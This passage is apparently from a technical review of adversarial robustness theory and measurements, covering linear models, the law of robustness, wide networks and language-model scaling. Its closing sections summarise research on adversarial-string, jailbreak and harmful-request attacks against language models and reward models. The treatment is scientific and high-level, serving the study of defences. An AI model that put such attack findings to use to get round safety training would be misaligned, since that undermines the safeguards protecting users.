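The weights that give the lowest adversarial risk at each level of clean risk are always a multiple k·w* of the true weights w*, with k between 0 and 1. The next table evaluates the paper's formula at ε = 0.5, with noise of variance 1 and true weights of length 1.

| k | Clean risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
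| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under this attack, the true weights do slightly worse than a model that always predicts zero. The first 20% of shrinkage raises clean risk by only 0.04 and lowers adversarial risk by 0.20.

At attack sizes below about 0.8, the trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy requires noise, because without it the true weights are optimal. The trade-off also depends on the adversary being able to change the true target value. If attacks left that value unchanged, the true weights would minimise both clean and adversarial error.

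For adversarial training on a finite training set, Javanmard and colleagues derive the limits of the standard and adversarial risks as n and d grow in proportion. The limits are computed by solving an optimisation problem with five scalar variables, and they closely match simulations with 1,000 features. As n/d rose from 4 to 64, the risks approached the best possible trade-off, and Javanmard and colleagues prove that the risks reach this trade-off as n/d tends to infinity.

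When there were more features than examples, moderate adversarial training lowered the clean risk as well. The clean risk fell most steeply when n was just below d, where an exact fit amplifies noise most and the norm term helps most. At n/d = 10 there was little noise to suppress, and clean risk began to rise at small training attacks.

The peak in the double-descent curve also moved to higher d/n as the training attack grew. The interpolation threshold of Ribeiro and colleagues probably explains this shift. For independent features of equal variance and d well above n, the threshold grows roughly like √(d/n), so under a larger training attack the model needs more features per example before it returns to an exact fit.

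### Adding random features

In these linear models, adding a weight also gives the adversary another input to change. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) separates the number of weights from the number of inputs. Its model computes N random features from a d-dimensional input and trains only the weights on those features. Each feature is the positive part of a random projection of the input, minus a constant. The target is a linear function of the input plus noise. The adversary makes l2 changes of size ε to the input, so it has d directions to change however large N is.

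Perturbing the input changes the features nonlinearly, but the training objective keeps its convex form. In the limit where N, n and d grow in proportion, the worst-case absolute error is the ordinary absolute error plus ε times the length of the score's gradient with respect to the input. This length is close to the same constant for almost all training examples, so adversarial training has the same objective as before, with a different norm of the weights.

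With n/d = 3 and practically no attack, the risk showed double descent and was lowest with infinitely many features. Attacks changed the curve in several ways:

- With noiseless targets and ε up to 0.5, the adversarial risk was lowest at a finite N above n and rose as they added more features. With noise of variance 0.5, the same happened for ε up to 0.05.
- With ε of 1 or more, the risk rose to a peak beyond N = n and then declined, but it never fell below the risk of a model that always predicts zero.
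- With a weak attack of 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 examples per input dimension, there was a setting in which the risk rose with N over the whole range.

The second finding needs careful interpretation because the attack is strong. The target's predictable part has a standard deviation of 1, and an attack of size 1 can shift the true answer by that much. With noise of variance 0.5, even the true linear rule would have an adversarial risk of about 2.6, compared with 1.5 for predicting zero. The attack's strength explains why no model does well, but not why training does worse than predicting zero. The training procedure could have returned the zero model, so returning a worse one is overfitting.

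The setup helps explain the third finding. With 100 examples per input dimension, a model with N = n/10 already has ten random features per input dimension, which is plenty for a linear target. Adding more features mostly makes it easier to fit noise.

Hassani and Javanmard use the same ε in training and testing, and they let their ridge penalty shrink to zero. Vilucchio and colleagues tuned the training ε and the ridge penalty in their latent-variable model, and its robust error rose only slightly with the number of features. Some of the "curse" may therefore come from not tuning these settings.

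### Noisy labels fitted harmlessly under attack

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, reach a far more favourable conclusion. As in Kondo's model, their data form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, and a fraction η of the labels are wrong. They train a linear classifier by gradient descent on adversarially perturbed examples. The classifier fits every wrong label, yet its clean and robust errors both come close to η.

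The theorem requires d to exceed a constant times both n² log n and n‖μ‖₂². With n fixed and d growing, the length of μ must grow like d^r, with r above 1/4 and at most 1/2. An l2 attack may have any size up to a constant, provided it is smaller than the training margin. For l_p attacks with p above 2, the attack must also be at most of order ‖μ‖₂/d^(1/q). This limit is severe for large p, where q is close to 1. For example, if d = 10,000, r = 0.4 and the signal is spread evenly over the features, the signal is about 0.4 per feature and the permitted attack is about 0.004, ignoring constants.

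The exponent 1/4 comes from how m = ⟨w, μ⟩/‖w‖₂, the distance from a cluster's centre to the boundary, scales with d. An l2 attack shortens this distance by ε. Chen and colleagues prove that m is at least of order ‖μ‖₂²/√d. With ‖μ‖₂ = d^r, this bound grows with d only if r is above 1/4. For the simpler label-weighted average, with 50 examples and 10% wrong labels, raising d from 10,000 to 1,000,000 increases m from about 11 to 21 if r = 0.3 but reduces it from 2.1 to 1.4 if r = 0.2. In the paper's simulations, which also used 50 examples and 10% wrong labels, the errors fell steadily towards 10% for r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 but eventually rose for r = 0.2.

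The result does not contradict Hassani and Javanmard's, because the signal scales differently in the two models. In the random-features model, signal strength stays fixed as N grows and the attack stays a fixed fraction of it, whereas in the cluster model the signal outgrows the attack. If ‖μ‖₂ stayed fixed, m for the label-weighted average would fall like 1/√d, and extra features would ruin that classifier too. Chen and colleagues add that their setting, with d above n² log n, isn't directly comparable to limits in which d and n grow in proportion. The error measures also differ. Squared error rises with every shift in the score, while classification error rises only when a sign flips.

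The theorem is also weak evidence that adversarial training itself helps. Gradient descent on attacked, separable data converges in direction to the weights of l2 length 1 that maximise the smallest value of yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖_q. Under an l2 attack, the second term equals ε for all such weights, so the maximiser is the ordinary maximum-margin classifier. Training on l2 attacks smaller than the margin therefore doesn't change the direction to which the weights converge. In the faint-feature model the margin is about 0.53, and training to convergence on attacks of 0.5 would leave label-preserving robust accuracy at 46%. Under l-infinity attacks the second term varies between weights, so Donhauser and colleagues could study a separate robust maximum-margin classifier.

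### When the attack hits the signal

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, show that adversarial training can make a classifier less robust to the same attack used in training. In their data model, the first feature is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the remaining d − 1 features are Gaussian noise of variance 1. The adversary can change only the first feature, by less than r/2. This never changes the true label, but it changes the true score, so the attack isn't label-preserving in the sense used for the latent-variable model.

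During training, the adversary moves every example towards the boundary, and the signal shrinks from r/2 to r/2 − ε_train. When there are more noise features than examples, those features can separate the training set without any help from the signal. Let γ be the largest margin they can achieve alone. The maximum-margin classifier then divides its weight between the first feature and the noise features in the ratio

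(r/2 − ε_train) : γ.

Since γ doesn't depend on the training attack, a stronger attack moves weight from the signal to the noise. The robust error under a test attack ε_test is

Φ(−(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test)/γ),

which rises with ε_train at every test attack, including zero.

With 1,000 features, 50 examples and r = 12, γ is about 4.4. Under a test attack of 4.5, the formula gives a robust error of about 2% after ordinary training and 30% after training on attacks of 4.5. Adversarial training also raises clean error from practically zero to 2%. The adversarially trained model is less sensitive to changes in the first feature, but only because it puts less weight on that feature, which determines the label.

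In the faint-feature model, adversarial training moved weight away from the noise features because the adversary exploited them. Here the adversary can perturb only the signal. Clarysse and colleagues extend the theorem to l1 attacks smaller than r/2, which also concentrate on the signal. The damage from adversarial training grows with d/n until ordinary training fails too and the gap between the two methods closes.

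Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks trained on images, for attacks that hide or degrade the object. When the attack was a 2 × 2 black mask on CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets of the data and a lower one on larger subsets. In the 2023 conference version, they trained networks to tell water birds from land birds while an adversary changed the lighting on the bird. With 20 training images, adversarial training made the predictions slightly harder to flip but raised the clean error by much more, so the robust error increased. With enough images, adversarial training did better than ordinary training.

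## Parameter counts that robust fitting requires

In several of the earlier models, extra parameters made a fit more brittle. But Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that when labels are noisy, a model with too few parameters cannot fit its training data both closely and smoothly. Fitting n data points generally takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a smooth function takes about nD, where D is the dimension of the input.

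Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂

for every pair of inputs. An l2 attack of size ε can therefore shift the score by at most Lε. For a linear model, L is ‖w‖₂.

Let σ² be the noise variance of the targets, and suppose that a model's mean squared training error is at most σ² − Δ. The true function has a training error of about σ², so a model can only get well below that by fitting some of the noise. The theorem states that, with high probability, every such model in a class with P parameters satisfies

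L ≥ (Δ/σ)·√(nD/P),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. For an exact fit Δ = σ², and the bound is σ√(nD/P). It depends on three main assumptions:

- The targets lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise. Without noise, the class could include a smooth function that is exactly right, however few parameters it has.
- The parameters have bounded size, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly. Otherwise a single real number could encode a huge list of functions in its digits.
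- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions of them rarely stray far from their average. Formally, a function with Lipschitz constant L deviates from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−Dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c.

Gaussian inputs with variance 1/D in each direction satisfy isoperimetry, and so do inputs spread evenly over a unit sphere. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions if the number of components is not too large relative to the number of examples. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, shows that a weaker form of concentration is enough if P is not too large relative to n. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption altogether for inputs in a bounded region. According to Peter, the bound for models with bounded weights is then of order √(n/P), without the factor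 of D.

### Why a small class cannot fit noise smoothly

Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and f is a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. To fit the labels exactly, f must equal +1 at about half of the training inputs and −1 at the rest. Isoperimetry keeps f close to its average on nearly all inputs, so at least one of these values must be rare, with probability at most about exp(−D/L²). The chance that f fits all n labels is then at most about exp(−nD/L²), ignoring constants.

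If the class contains N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N·exp(−nD/L²). A class with P bounded parameters behaves like a finite class whose log N is about P, because rounding the parameters hardly changes the functions. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless P is at least about nD/L², which rearranges to the bound on L. For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke apply the same argument to the correlation between f and the noise.

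For instance, if 50,000 examples have coin-flip labels and inputs on a unit sphere in 100 dimensions, nD is 5 million. The bound on L is then √100 = 10 with 50,000 parameters, about 3.2 with 500,000, and 1 with 5 million. An exact fit has a score of 1 or −1 at each training input, so a Lipschitz constant of 10 guarantees only that attacks shorter than 0.1 cannot flip the sign at those inputs.

These figures ignore the constants, which matter a great deal. Peter gives a version with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512, but did not try to optimise them. With P = n, his bound can exceed 1 only when D is above about a million. The law therefore describes how quantities scale, and the proven version gives no useful number for a dataset like MNIST.

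Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real data in what they call a highly speculative discussion. They describe ImageNet as 14 million photographs of about 200,000 numbers each. Assuming an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude lower than that, they estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks had 0.1 to 1 billion. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. That would put nD, the number of images times the effective dimension, at 560 million, which is within the range of the networks they considered too small.

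The bound still applies when a large robust network is compressed into a small one. If only s of the P parameters are nonzero, s replaces P in the bound, apart from a factor logarithmic in P. Early stopping avoids the bound by keeping the training error at the noise level, where the theorem doesn't apply.

### Linear models gain nothing from extra features

A linear model on raw inputs has one weight per input coordinate, so P = D and the bound for an exact fit is σ√n, however many features one adds. The excess parameters in most of the earlier models therefore do not lower the bound.

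The minimum-norm interpolator comes close to this bound. When inputs are rescaled to a length of about 1 and D is much larger than n, fitting the noise adds about σ²n to the squared length of the weights, by Ribeiro and Schön's formula for features of equal variance. The Lipschitz constant is then at least about σ√n, consistent with the law.

With faint features, the law gives a much weaker bound. For Gaussian inputs scaled to a typical length of 1, D/c equals the effective dimension, which is 101 in the case with 1,000 examples and 100,000 faint features. The bound is therefore only about σ, while fitting the noise adds a length of about 32σ to the weights in the same units. When the labels are noiseless, as in the original version of that model, the theorem does not apply, although the interpolator is brittle.

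### A smooth fit that predicts nothing

Bubeck and Sellke show that about nD parameters are enough, using a construction for inputs on a high-dimensional sphere, where random points are nearly always more than 1 apart. They place a bump around each training input, with a height equal to the input's label, that falls to zero at distance 1. The sum of the bumps fits every label exactly and has a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or D. Describing this function takes n(D + 1) numbers, namely the training inputs and their labels. With fewer parameters, one can first project the inputs onto P/n dimensions, which brings them closer together and makes the bumps steeper. The resulting Lipschitz constant is of order √(nD/P), so the law is essentially tight.

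The construction shows that a smooth exact fit exists, but that fit is useless as a classifier. A new input on the sphere is typically about 1.41 from every training input, which puts it outside every bump, so its score is zero. A small Lipschitz constant limits how much an attack can change the score, but it does not make the scores on new inputs large enough to withstand that change.

A rule's Lipschitz constant L can be large even when few inputs are vulnerable, because L depends only on where the rule is steepest. Suppose we alter a smooth rule that predicts well, with scores near ±1, only within 0.1 of each training input, so that it matches the noisy labels. Near a mislabelled input the score has to change by about 2 over a distance of 0.1, so L is about 20. An attack of size 0.1 can move a new input into an altered region only if the input lies within 0.2 of a training point. With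 50,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the probability of this is below 10⁻⁶⁰, so the altered rule is about as robust on new inputs as the original.

Bubeck and Sellke also note that an exact fit can have an exponentially small average squared gradient, so their theorem has to concern the maximum gradient. The theorem therefore gives no lower bound on the share of inputs whose predicted label an adversary can flip. Paleka and Sanyal's classifiers on the sphere fit noisy labels with almost no adversarial risk, which is consistent with the theorem.

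### Average distance to the boundary

The Lipschitz constant also works poorly for classifiers. A classifier's output jumps from −1 to +1, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite, and rescaling the underlying score can make the score's constant arbitrarily small. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses class stability, S, the average l2 distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently.

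Their main result covers a finite class of classifiers and takes P to be the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which must be at least n. Suppose that even the best classifier in the class has an error of at least Δ on new data, because of label noise or because the class is too limited. Then, under mild conditions and with high probability, every classifier whose training error is at least Δ below that best error satisfies

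S < max{ (3K/Δ)·√(cP/(nD)), √((8c/D)·log(6K/Δ)) },

where K is a constant. When P is close to n, stability can be at most of order 1/√D. A classifier that fits this closely can have a stability of order 1 only if P is of order nD, as in the earlier law. This version allows discontinuous classifiers and counts classification errors directly, and its average depends on typical inputs instead of on the steepest place.

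However, the theorem adds no constraint on classifiers that predict each class half the time when the inputs are spread evenly over a single unit sphere. Such classifiers have a stability of at most about 0.8/√D regardless of their number of parameters, and the theorem's limit is always above this. The stability is this low because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the boundary of any set that covers half of it, and a flat cut through the centre gives the largest average distance to the boundary. The theorem can be informative when one predicted class is rare, or when the classes form separate clusters, a case to which von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends.

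For classes with continuous parameters, a tiny change in a parameter can flip every label. For instance, the score w·tanh(x) changes sign everywhere as w passes through zero. Von Berg and colleagues therefore use the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant, which they call normalised co-stability. They prove a similar limit for this quantity, which again can be large only once P reaches order nD. But normalised co-stability is only a lower bound on class stability, so even though it must be low for a model with too few parameters, the model's inputs could still be far from the decision boundary.

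The experiments used fully connected networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, all trained to at least 99% training accuracy. Stability rose with width and then levelled off, much as test accuracy did, while the norms of the weights followed a different pattern. Each distance estimate was the length of the shortest successful attack found, which overstates the true distance whenever the search missed a shorter attack. When no attack of length up to 2 succeeded, the distance was recorded as 2, which understates it.

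Stability also does not depend on whether the answer is right. The fully connected networks had a test accuracy of only about 50% on CIFAR-10, so about half of the distances in the average are for wrong answers. Greater width also did not always help, because on synthetic Gaussian data with a large variance, stability eventually fell as the networks became wider.

### Robust networks that training does not find

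A lower bound on P shows that a smooth fit to noisy labels needs many parameters, and the bump construction shows that such a fit exists, but neither shows that training will find one. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that training can fail to find a robust network even when a small one exists.

The data form k clusters in D dimensions, and all points in a cluster have the same label. The cluster centres have length √D and are nearly orthogonal, so clusters with different labels are far apart. The model is a two-layer ReLU network, which is a sum of neurons of the form v·max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ + b). Training adjusts all the weights.

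A robust network needs only one neuron per cluster. For a cluster with centre μ and label y, the neuron has w = 4μ/D, b = −2 and v = y. At the centre, ⟨w, x⟩ is 4, so the neuron's output is 2. On the other clusters, ⟨w, x⟩ is close to zero, and the negative b switches the neuron off. Only one neuron is active near any input, so an adversary can exploit only one direction at a time.

A linear classifier can also separate these clusters, with weights equal to the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by D. Its score is about 1 or −1 at each centre, but a perturbation can combine the directions of all k centres. The weights have length √(k/D), so a perturbation of length only √(D/k) can change the predicted label.

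Let D = 10,000 and k = 25, with exactly orthogonal centres of length 100 and very little spread around them. Starting from a cluster's centre, an adversary needs a perturbation of length 71 to change the robust network's prediction. This is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier could do better for all the clusters. A perturbation of length 20 is enough to change the linear classifier's prediction.

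Frei and colleagues prove that trained ReLU networks behave like the linear classifier in this respect. Under gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss, once the training loss is below 1/n, the weights converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximum margin, with the margin defined over all the network's weights. With high probability, every network at such a point classifies new data well. But if each label has a constant share of the clusters, a single perturbation of order √(D/k), with its sign depending on the class, flips the classification of nearly every input. The same perturbation works against every network training might converge to.

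The theorem holds at any width, so adding neurons does not remove the problem, and it holds even when training examples far outnumber input dimensions. In the example, the robust network has about 250,000 parameters. With a million training examples, nD would be 10 billion, but the law of robustness does not apply because the labels contain no noise. The failure comes from the solution gradient flow selects, not from a shortage of parameters.

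With k clusters, the harmful perturbation is about 1/√k of the length of a cluster centre. In the example that is 20%, which is not small. Reducing it to 1% would take about 10,000 clusters, and the theorem's assumptions would then require more than 100,000 dimensions. The result also concerns ordinary training continued until the direction of the weights converges, so early stopping or adversarial training might still find a more robust network.

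Whether more parameters help training also depends on the model. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. Models with random features stayed non-robust at every level of overparameterisation. Certain linearised networks, however, reached the law's limit once P was of order nD.

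## Measurements on wide networks and large models

Most of the models discussed so far are linear in the weights that training adjusts. Deep networks generally are not, but very wide networks whose features barely change during training come close, as do linear classifiers trained on the frozen features of a larger network.

### When a network is linear in its weights

A small change in a network's weights changes its output almost linearly. If v is the list of changes since the start of training, then

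f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ⟨v, φ(x)⟩,

where f₀ is the untrained network and φ(x) is the gradient of its output with respect to the weights. This is a linear model with one feature per weight. As Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, explain, the approximation becomes exact for infinitely wide networks with suitable starting weights and a low learning rate. The inner products ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, called the neural tangent kernel, then stay fixed. If the untrained output is zero, gradient descent on the squared error ends at the minimum-norm interpolator in these features.

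As with other fixed features, the score's gradient with respect to x plays the role of the weight vector for small attacks. Tsilivis and Kempe derive this gradient from the architecture and the training data alone, so one can compute an attack before training the network. They tested such attacks on wide two-layer networks, including one trained to distinguish cars from planes in CIFAR-10. The attacks lowered accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the trained weights, and eventually drove robust accuracy to 0%. For these networks, the linear model predicts both the brittleness and which perturbations will work.

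Tsilivis and Kempe also split the fit into parts, one for each eigenvector vᵢ of the matrix of inner products between training inputs. Part i adds (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ to the squared norm of the fitted weights, where λᵢ is the eigenvalue, so small eigenvalues increase the norm. In the faint-feature model with T = 100, the eigenvector that corresponds to x₁ has an eigenvalue of about 1,100. The others have eigenvalues of about 100 and account for 86% of the squared norm. On images, Tsilivis and Kempe found that the parts with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Gradient descent fits these parts first, which is consistent with the benefits of early stopping.

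But the analogy is limited. In the faint-feature model, keeping only the part with the largest eigenvalue raises label-preserving robust accuracy from 19% to about 87%. When Tsilivis and Kempe kept only the robust parts of image kernels, they could not get a classifier that was both robust and usefully accurate.

A linear classifier on frozen features is exactly linear in its trained weights w, but its robustness also depends on the frozen network. If that network can stretch a small input change by a factor of up to L, an l2 attack of size ε can shift the score by up to Lε‖w‖₂. A ridge penalty can shorten w or turn it away from the most stretched directions, but it cannot reduce L.

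### Where the approximation stops

A network's features change during ordinary training. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that it rotated substantially early in training. Under adversarial training against l-infinity attacks of 8/255, the kernel rotated further but settled sooner, and its top 20 eigenvectors had more relative weight. Results for fixed features may therefore underestimate what adversarial training can do in a real network, although a linear description might work again once the kernel settles.

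A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures the robustness of GPT and Pythia language models by perturbing these embeddings. Linear theory is relevant to such perturbations when they are small, but an attacker who can only change the text has to jump from one token's embedding to another's. Robustness to small embedding changes is therefore only indirect evidence of robustness to text attacks.

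Many attacks on language models also add text instead of altering the original words. Their natural budget is the number of added tokens or the computing power used to find them. Attacks that cover part of an image are similar. Without a bound on the norm of the perturbation, Hölder's inequality doesn't limit how much the score can change.

### Wider image classifiers

Early studies of network width disagreed about whether extra parameters increase or reduce robustness. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, suspected that failed attacks might explain the disagreement. An attacker searches for a network's worst perturbation, usually by following the gradient, and the search can stall if the gradient is uninformative or the attack's settings are poor. The input is then counted as robust only because the search failed. If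 searches fail more often on wide networks, width will appear to improve robustness.

Gupta and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, each in ten sizes and with ordinary training. They then attacked the networks with perturbations of l2 norm up to 1.5, 3.0 and 0.3 respectively. Larger networks of all three types had clearly lower error under attack. AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, gave the same trend, and six checks for known kinds of attack failure found no problem. This is good evidence that the trend is real for these networks, though no set of checks can prove that an attack found the worst perturbation.

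Clean error also fell as the networks grew, and the error under attack includes inputs that the network already got wrong. This can't fully explain the gain in robustness, because Gupta and colleagues found that robustness kept improving after clean accuracy stopped improving.

This does not clearly contradict the linear models in which extra parameters did harm. In most of those models, each extra weight gave the adversary another input to change, whereas widening a network adds no inputs. The random-features model of Hassani and Javanmard is a closer comparison, but its harmful effect appeared in regression after adversarial training, which Gupta and colleagues did not study. Vilucchio and colleagues tested a small network with label-preserving attacks, but its width was fixed, so the test does not show how width affects robustness. Under the law of robustness, wide networks can fit noisy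 labels more smoothly, but the law does not imply that training finds a smooth fit.

### Larger image models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Success rates were close to 50% for ResNet50 and below 15% for DINOv2-G, a much larger model. The fitted line would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the trend can't continue indefinitely.

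The paper concludes that model size itself provides a "fundamental defensive advantage". This seems too strong, because the models also differ in their architectures and training methods. The tests combined random perturbations, masks, added objects, corrupted images and artistic renditions. None of these is a worst-case perturbation of bounded norm, and in a linear model the gap between the effects of random and worst-case noise grows with dimension. A large model could therefore do well on average across these tests and still fail under a small, well-chosen perturbation.

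*VanillaBench* (2026) uses worst-case attacks, but it compares published robust models instead of varying model size. On CIFAR-10, with l-infinity changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the models' robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 27% to 64% and their clean accuracy from 82% to 94%. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4, robust accuracy ranges from 26% to 64% and clean accuracy from 50% to 84%. The robust models have substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary models of the same architecture. Javanmard and colleagues derived a similar loss for linear regression that persists even with unlimited data. The benchmark cannot distinguish this kind of loss from one that more training data would remove.

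### Adversarially trained vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to set how much each patch contributes to the output. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version with one attention layer. Each input has M patches, one of which contains a signal, μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the label. The two signals are perpendicular and both have length ‖μ‖. The other patches contain Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. Every label is correct, so benign overfitting here means fitting the N attacked training examples almost exactly while keeping a low error on new inputs.

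The adversary can change every patch by up to τ in l2 norm. The size of τ determines what training produces:

- If τ is below about ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the width of the attention layer, attention learns to focus on the signal patch.
- If τ is larger but still below some fraction of ‖μ‖, attention stays almost uniform. The transformer then averages its patches and becomes a linear model. Benign overfitting is still possible, but it takes M times as many training steps and a stronger signal.
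- If τ is at least ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the first two cases, Zhang and colleagues bound the robust error by an expression that simplifies to

exp(−C(‖μ‖ − τ)²/σ²),

for some constant C. The linear classifier on two Gaussian clusters behaved in much the same way, with an l2 attack shortening the distance to the boundary by the attack's own size.

Zhang and colleagues require nearly the same signal strength relative to the noise as Chen, Cao and Gu assumed for linear classifiers, although they say their analysis does not need that assumption. Chen, Cao and Gu required ‖μ‖ to grow faster than d^(1/4). Zhang and colleagues require N‖μ‖²/(σ²d) to be at least a constant and d to be well above N², which together imply that ‖μ‖ is at least of order σd^(1/4).

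The "fraction of ‖μ‖" also depends strongly on the number of patches, M, which the theorem treats as a constant. With uniform attention, only one patch carries the signal, but the adversary can change all M. A short calculation shows that even the best linear average fails once τ exceeds ‖μ‖/(√2·M), which is 35% of the signal's length with two patches and only 4.4% with 16. The limit for any classifier is 71%, because the adversary can then move either signal to the midpoint between the two.

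In an experiment with two patches, attention focused on the signal when τ was 2% of ‖μ‖. At 10%, attention stayed spread out, though the model still fitted the training data. At 50%, training failed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to their impossibility theorem, but the theorem applies only when τ is at least 100% of ‖μ‖. The 35% limit for uniform attention fits the result better.

The theorem requires impractically large dimensions. With 22 training examples and a target training loss of 0.01, d_h must be about 5 million and d about 2 × 10¹³, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding synthetic experiment used d_h = 128 and d = 1,024, but the boundary between low and high test accuracy still roughly followed the predicted combination of sample size and signal strength.

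Zhang and colleagues also adversarially trained only the last attention layer of a pretrained ViT-Base model, using noisy versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. This resembles training a linear classifier on frozen features, although attention is not linear in its weights. Clean and robust accuracy rose with more examples and less noise. Almost any theory would predict that, and the experiment did not vary the model's size, so it provides little evidence about overparameterisation.

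### Language models: size alone

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained language models to sort texts into two classes. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Their attacks add a short string to a text. The attack success rate is the share of texts classified correctly before the attack that the model misclassifies after it.

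Without adversarial training, the effect of model size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack's success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On spam detection, it was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. The Qwen2.5 results were similarly mixed.

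These experiments cannot test what happens when a model becomes overparameterised. Each model had 20,000 examples for its classification task, so even the smallest had about 380 weights per example. All the models are therefore far past the point where the number of weights equals the number of examples, which is where linear theory predicts the sharpest changes. Larger models also start with better features from pretraining, so the models differ in more than size.

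Other measurements are also mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score the quality of answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and no known adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, but attacks that insert a sentence succeeded more often as size increased. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier work, including a study that found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Another study in the review found that larger models needed fewer examples of bad behaviour in the prompt before they copied it.

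Size seems to help more when changes aren't chosen to do the most damage. *FLUKE* (2025) made linguistic edits to maths problems and scored how badly they disrupted three Llama 3.1 models. For spelling changes, the score fell from 10% at 8 billion parameters to 2% at 70 billion and stayed there at 405 billion. For negation, the scores were 22%, 17% and 18%. Averaged over all eleven kinds of edit, they were 10.8%, 3.8% and 5.4%, so the largest model was no better than the middle one.

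*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested models on words split into random, unusual tokens. On multilingual maths problems, this reduced accuracy by 21% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 16% for a 14-billion-parameter one, although the two had nearly the same accuracy on normally split text.

### Size combined with adversarial training

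Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect than model size. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness. They kept any initial advantage but did not extend it.

Size also helped consistently in one other test, in which Howe and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 chat models to make them answer harmful requests. Safety training may explain this result, because the models had already gone through it and Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from it.

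The protection depended on the attack used in training. After training on adversarial strings added at the end of a text, large models kept most of their robustness when the string appeared slightly earlier, while small models kept less. Models of all sizes lacked reliable robustness when the string came at the beginning. Linear models on raw inputs have a similar weakness, because training against changes to some features directly penalises only the weights on those features.

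Canale reanalysed the released data and found that training on random strings did not bring the success rate of the stronger, gradient-guided attack down to 10% at any size. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. This is roughly what one would expect from a linear model, where random perturbations are much weaker than chosen ones.

### What defence and attack cost

Larger models need fewer training examples to become robust, but each example takes more computing power. Canale measured this tradeoff for eight Pythia models on spam detection, using a preregistered analysis plan. The computing power needed to bring attack success down to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters and the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. The number of training examples needed fell as N^(−0.42).

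A model ten times larger needs about four times as much computing power for its defence. Its pretraining needs ten times as much, because all Pythia models saw the same amount of text. The computing power used for defence therefore fell from about 0.3% of that used for pretraining in the smallest model to 0.03% in the largest.

The exponent is less certain than its interval suggests. Howe and colleagues gave smaller models more rounds of training and strengthened the training attack more slowly for them, which probably inflated the amount of training needed to defend them. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same training schedule, the estimated exponent is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the amount of training needed rises with model size.

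The computation needed for an attack also rises with model size. Larger Pythia models took more search steps to fool, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Each step requires running the model, so attacking a larger model took more computation even when the number of steps was about the same.

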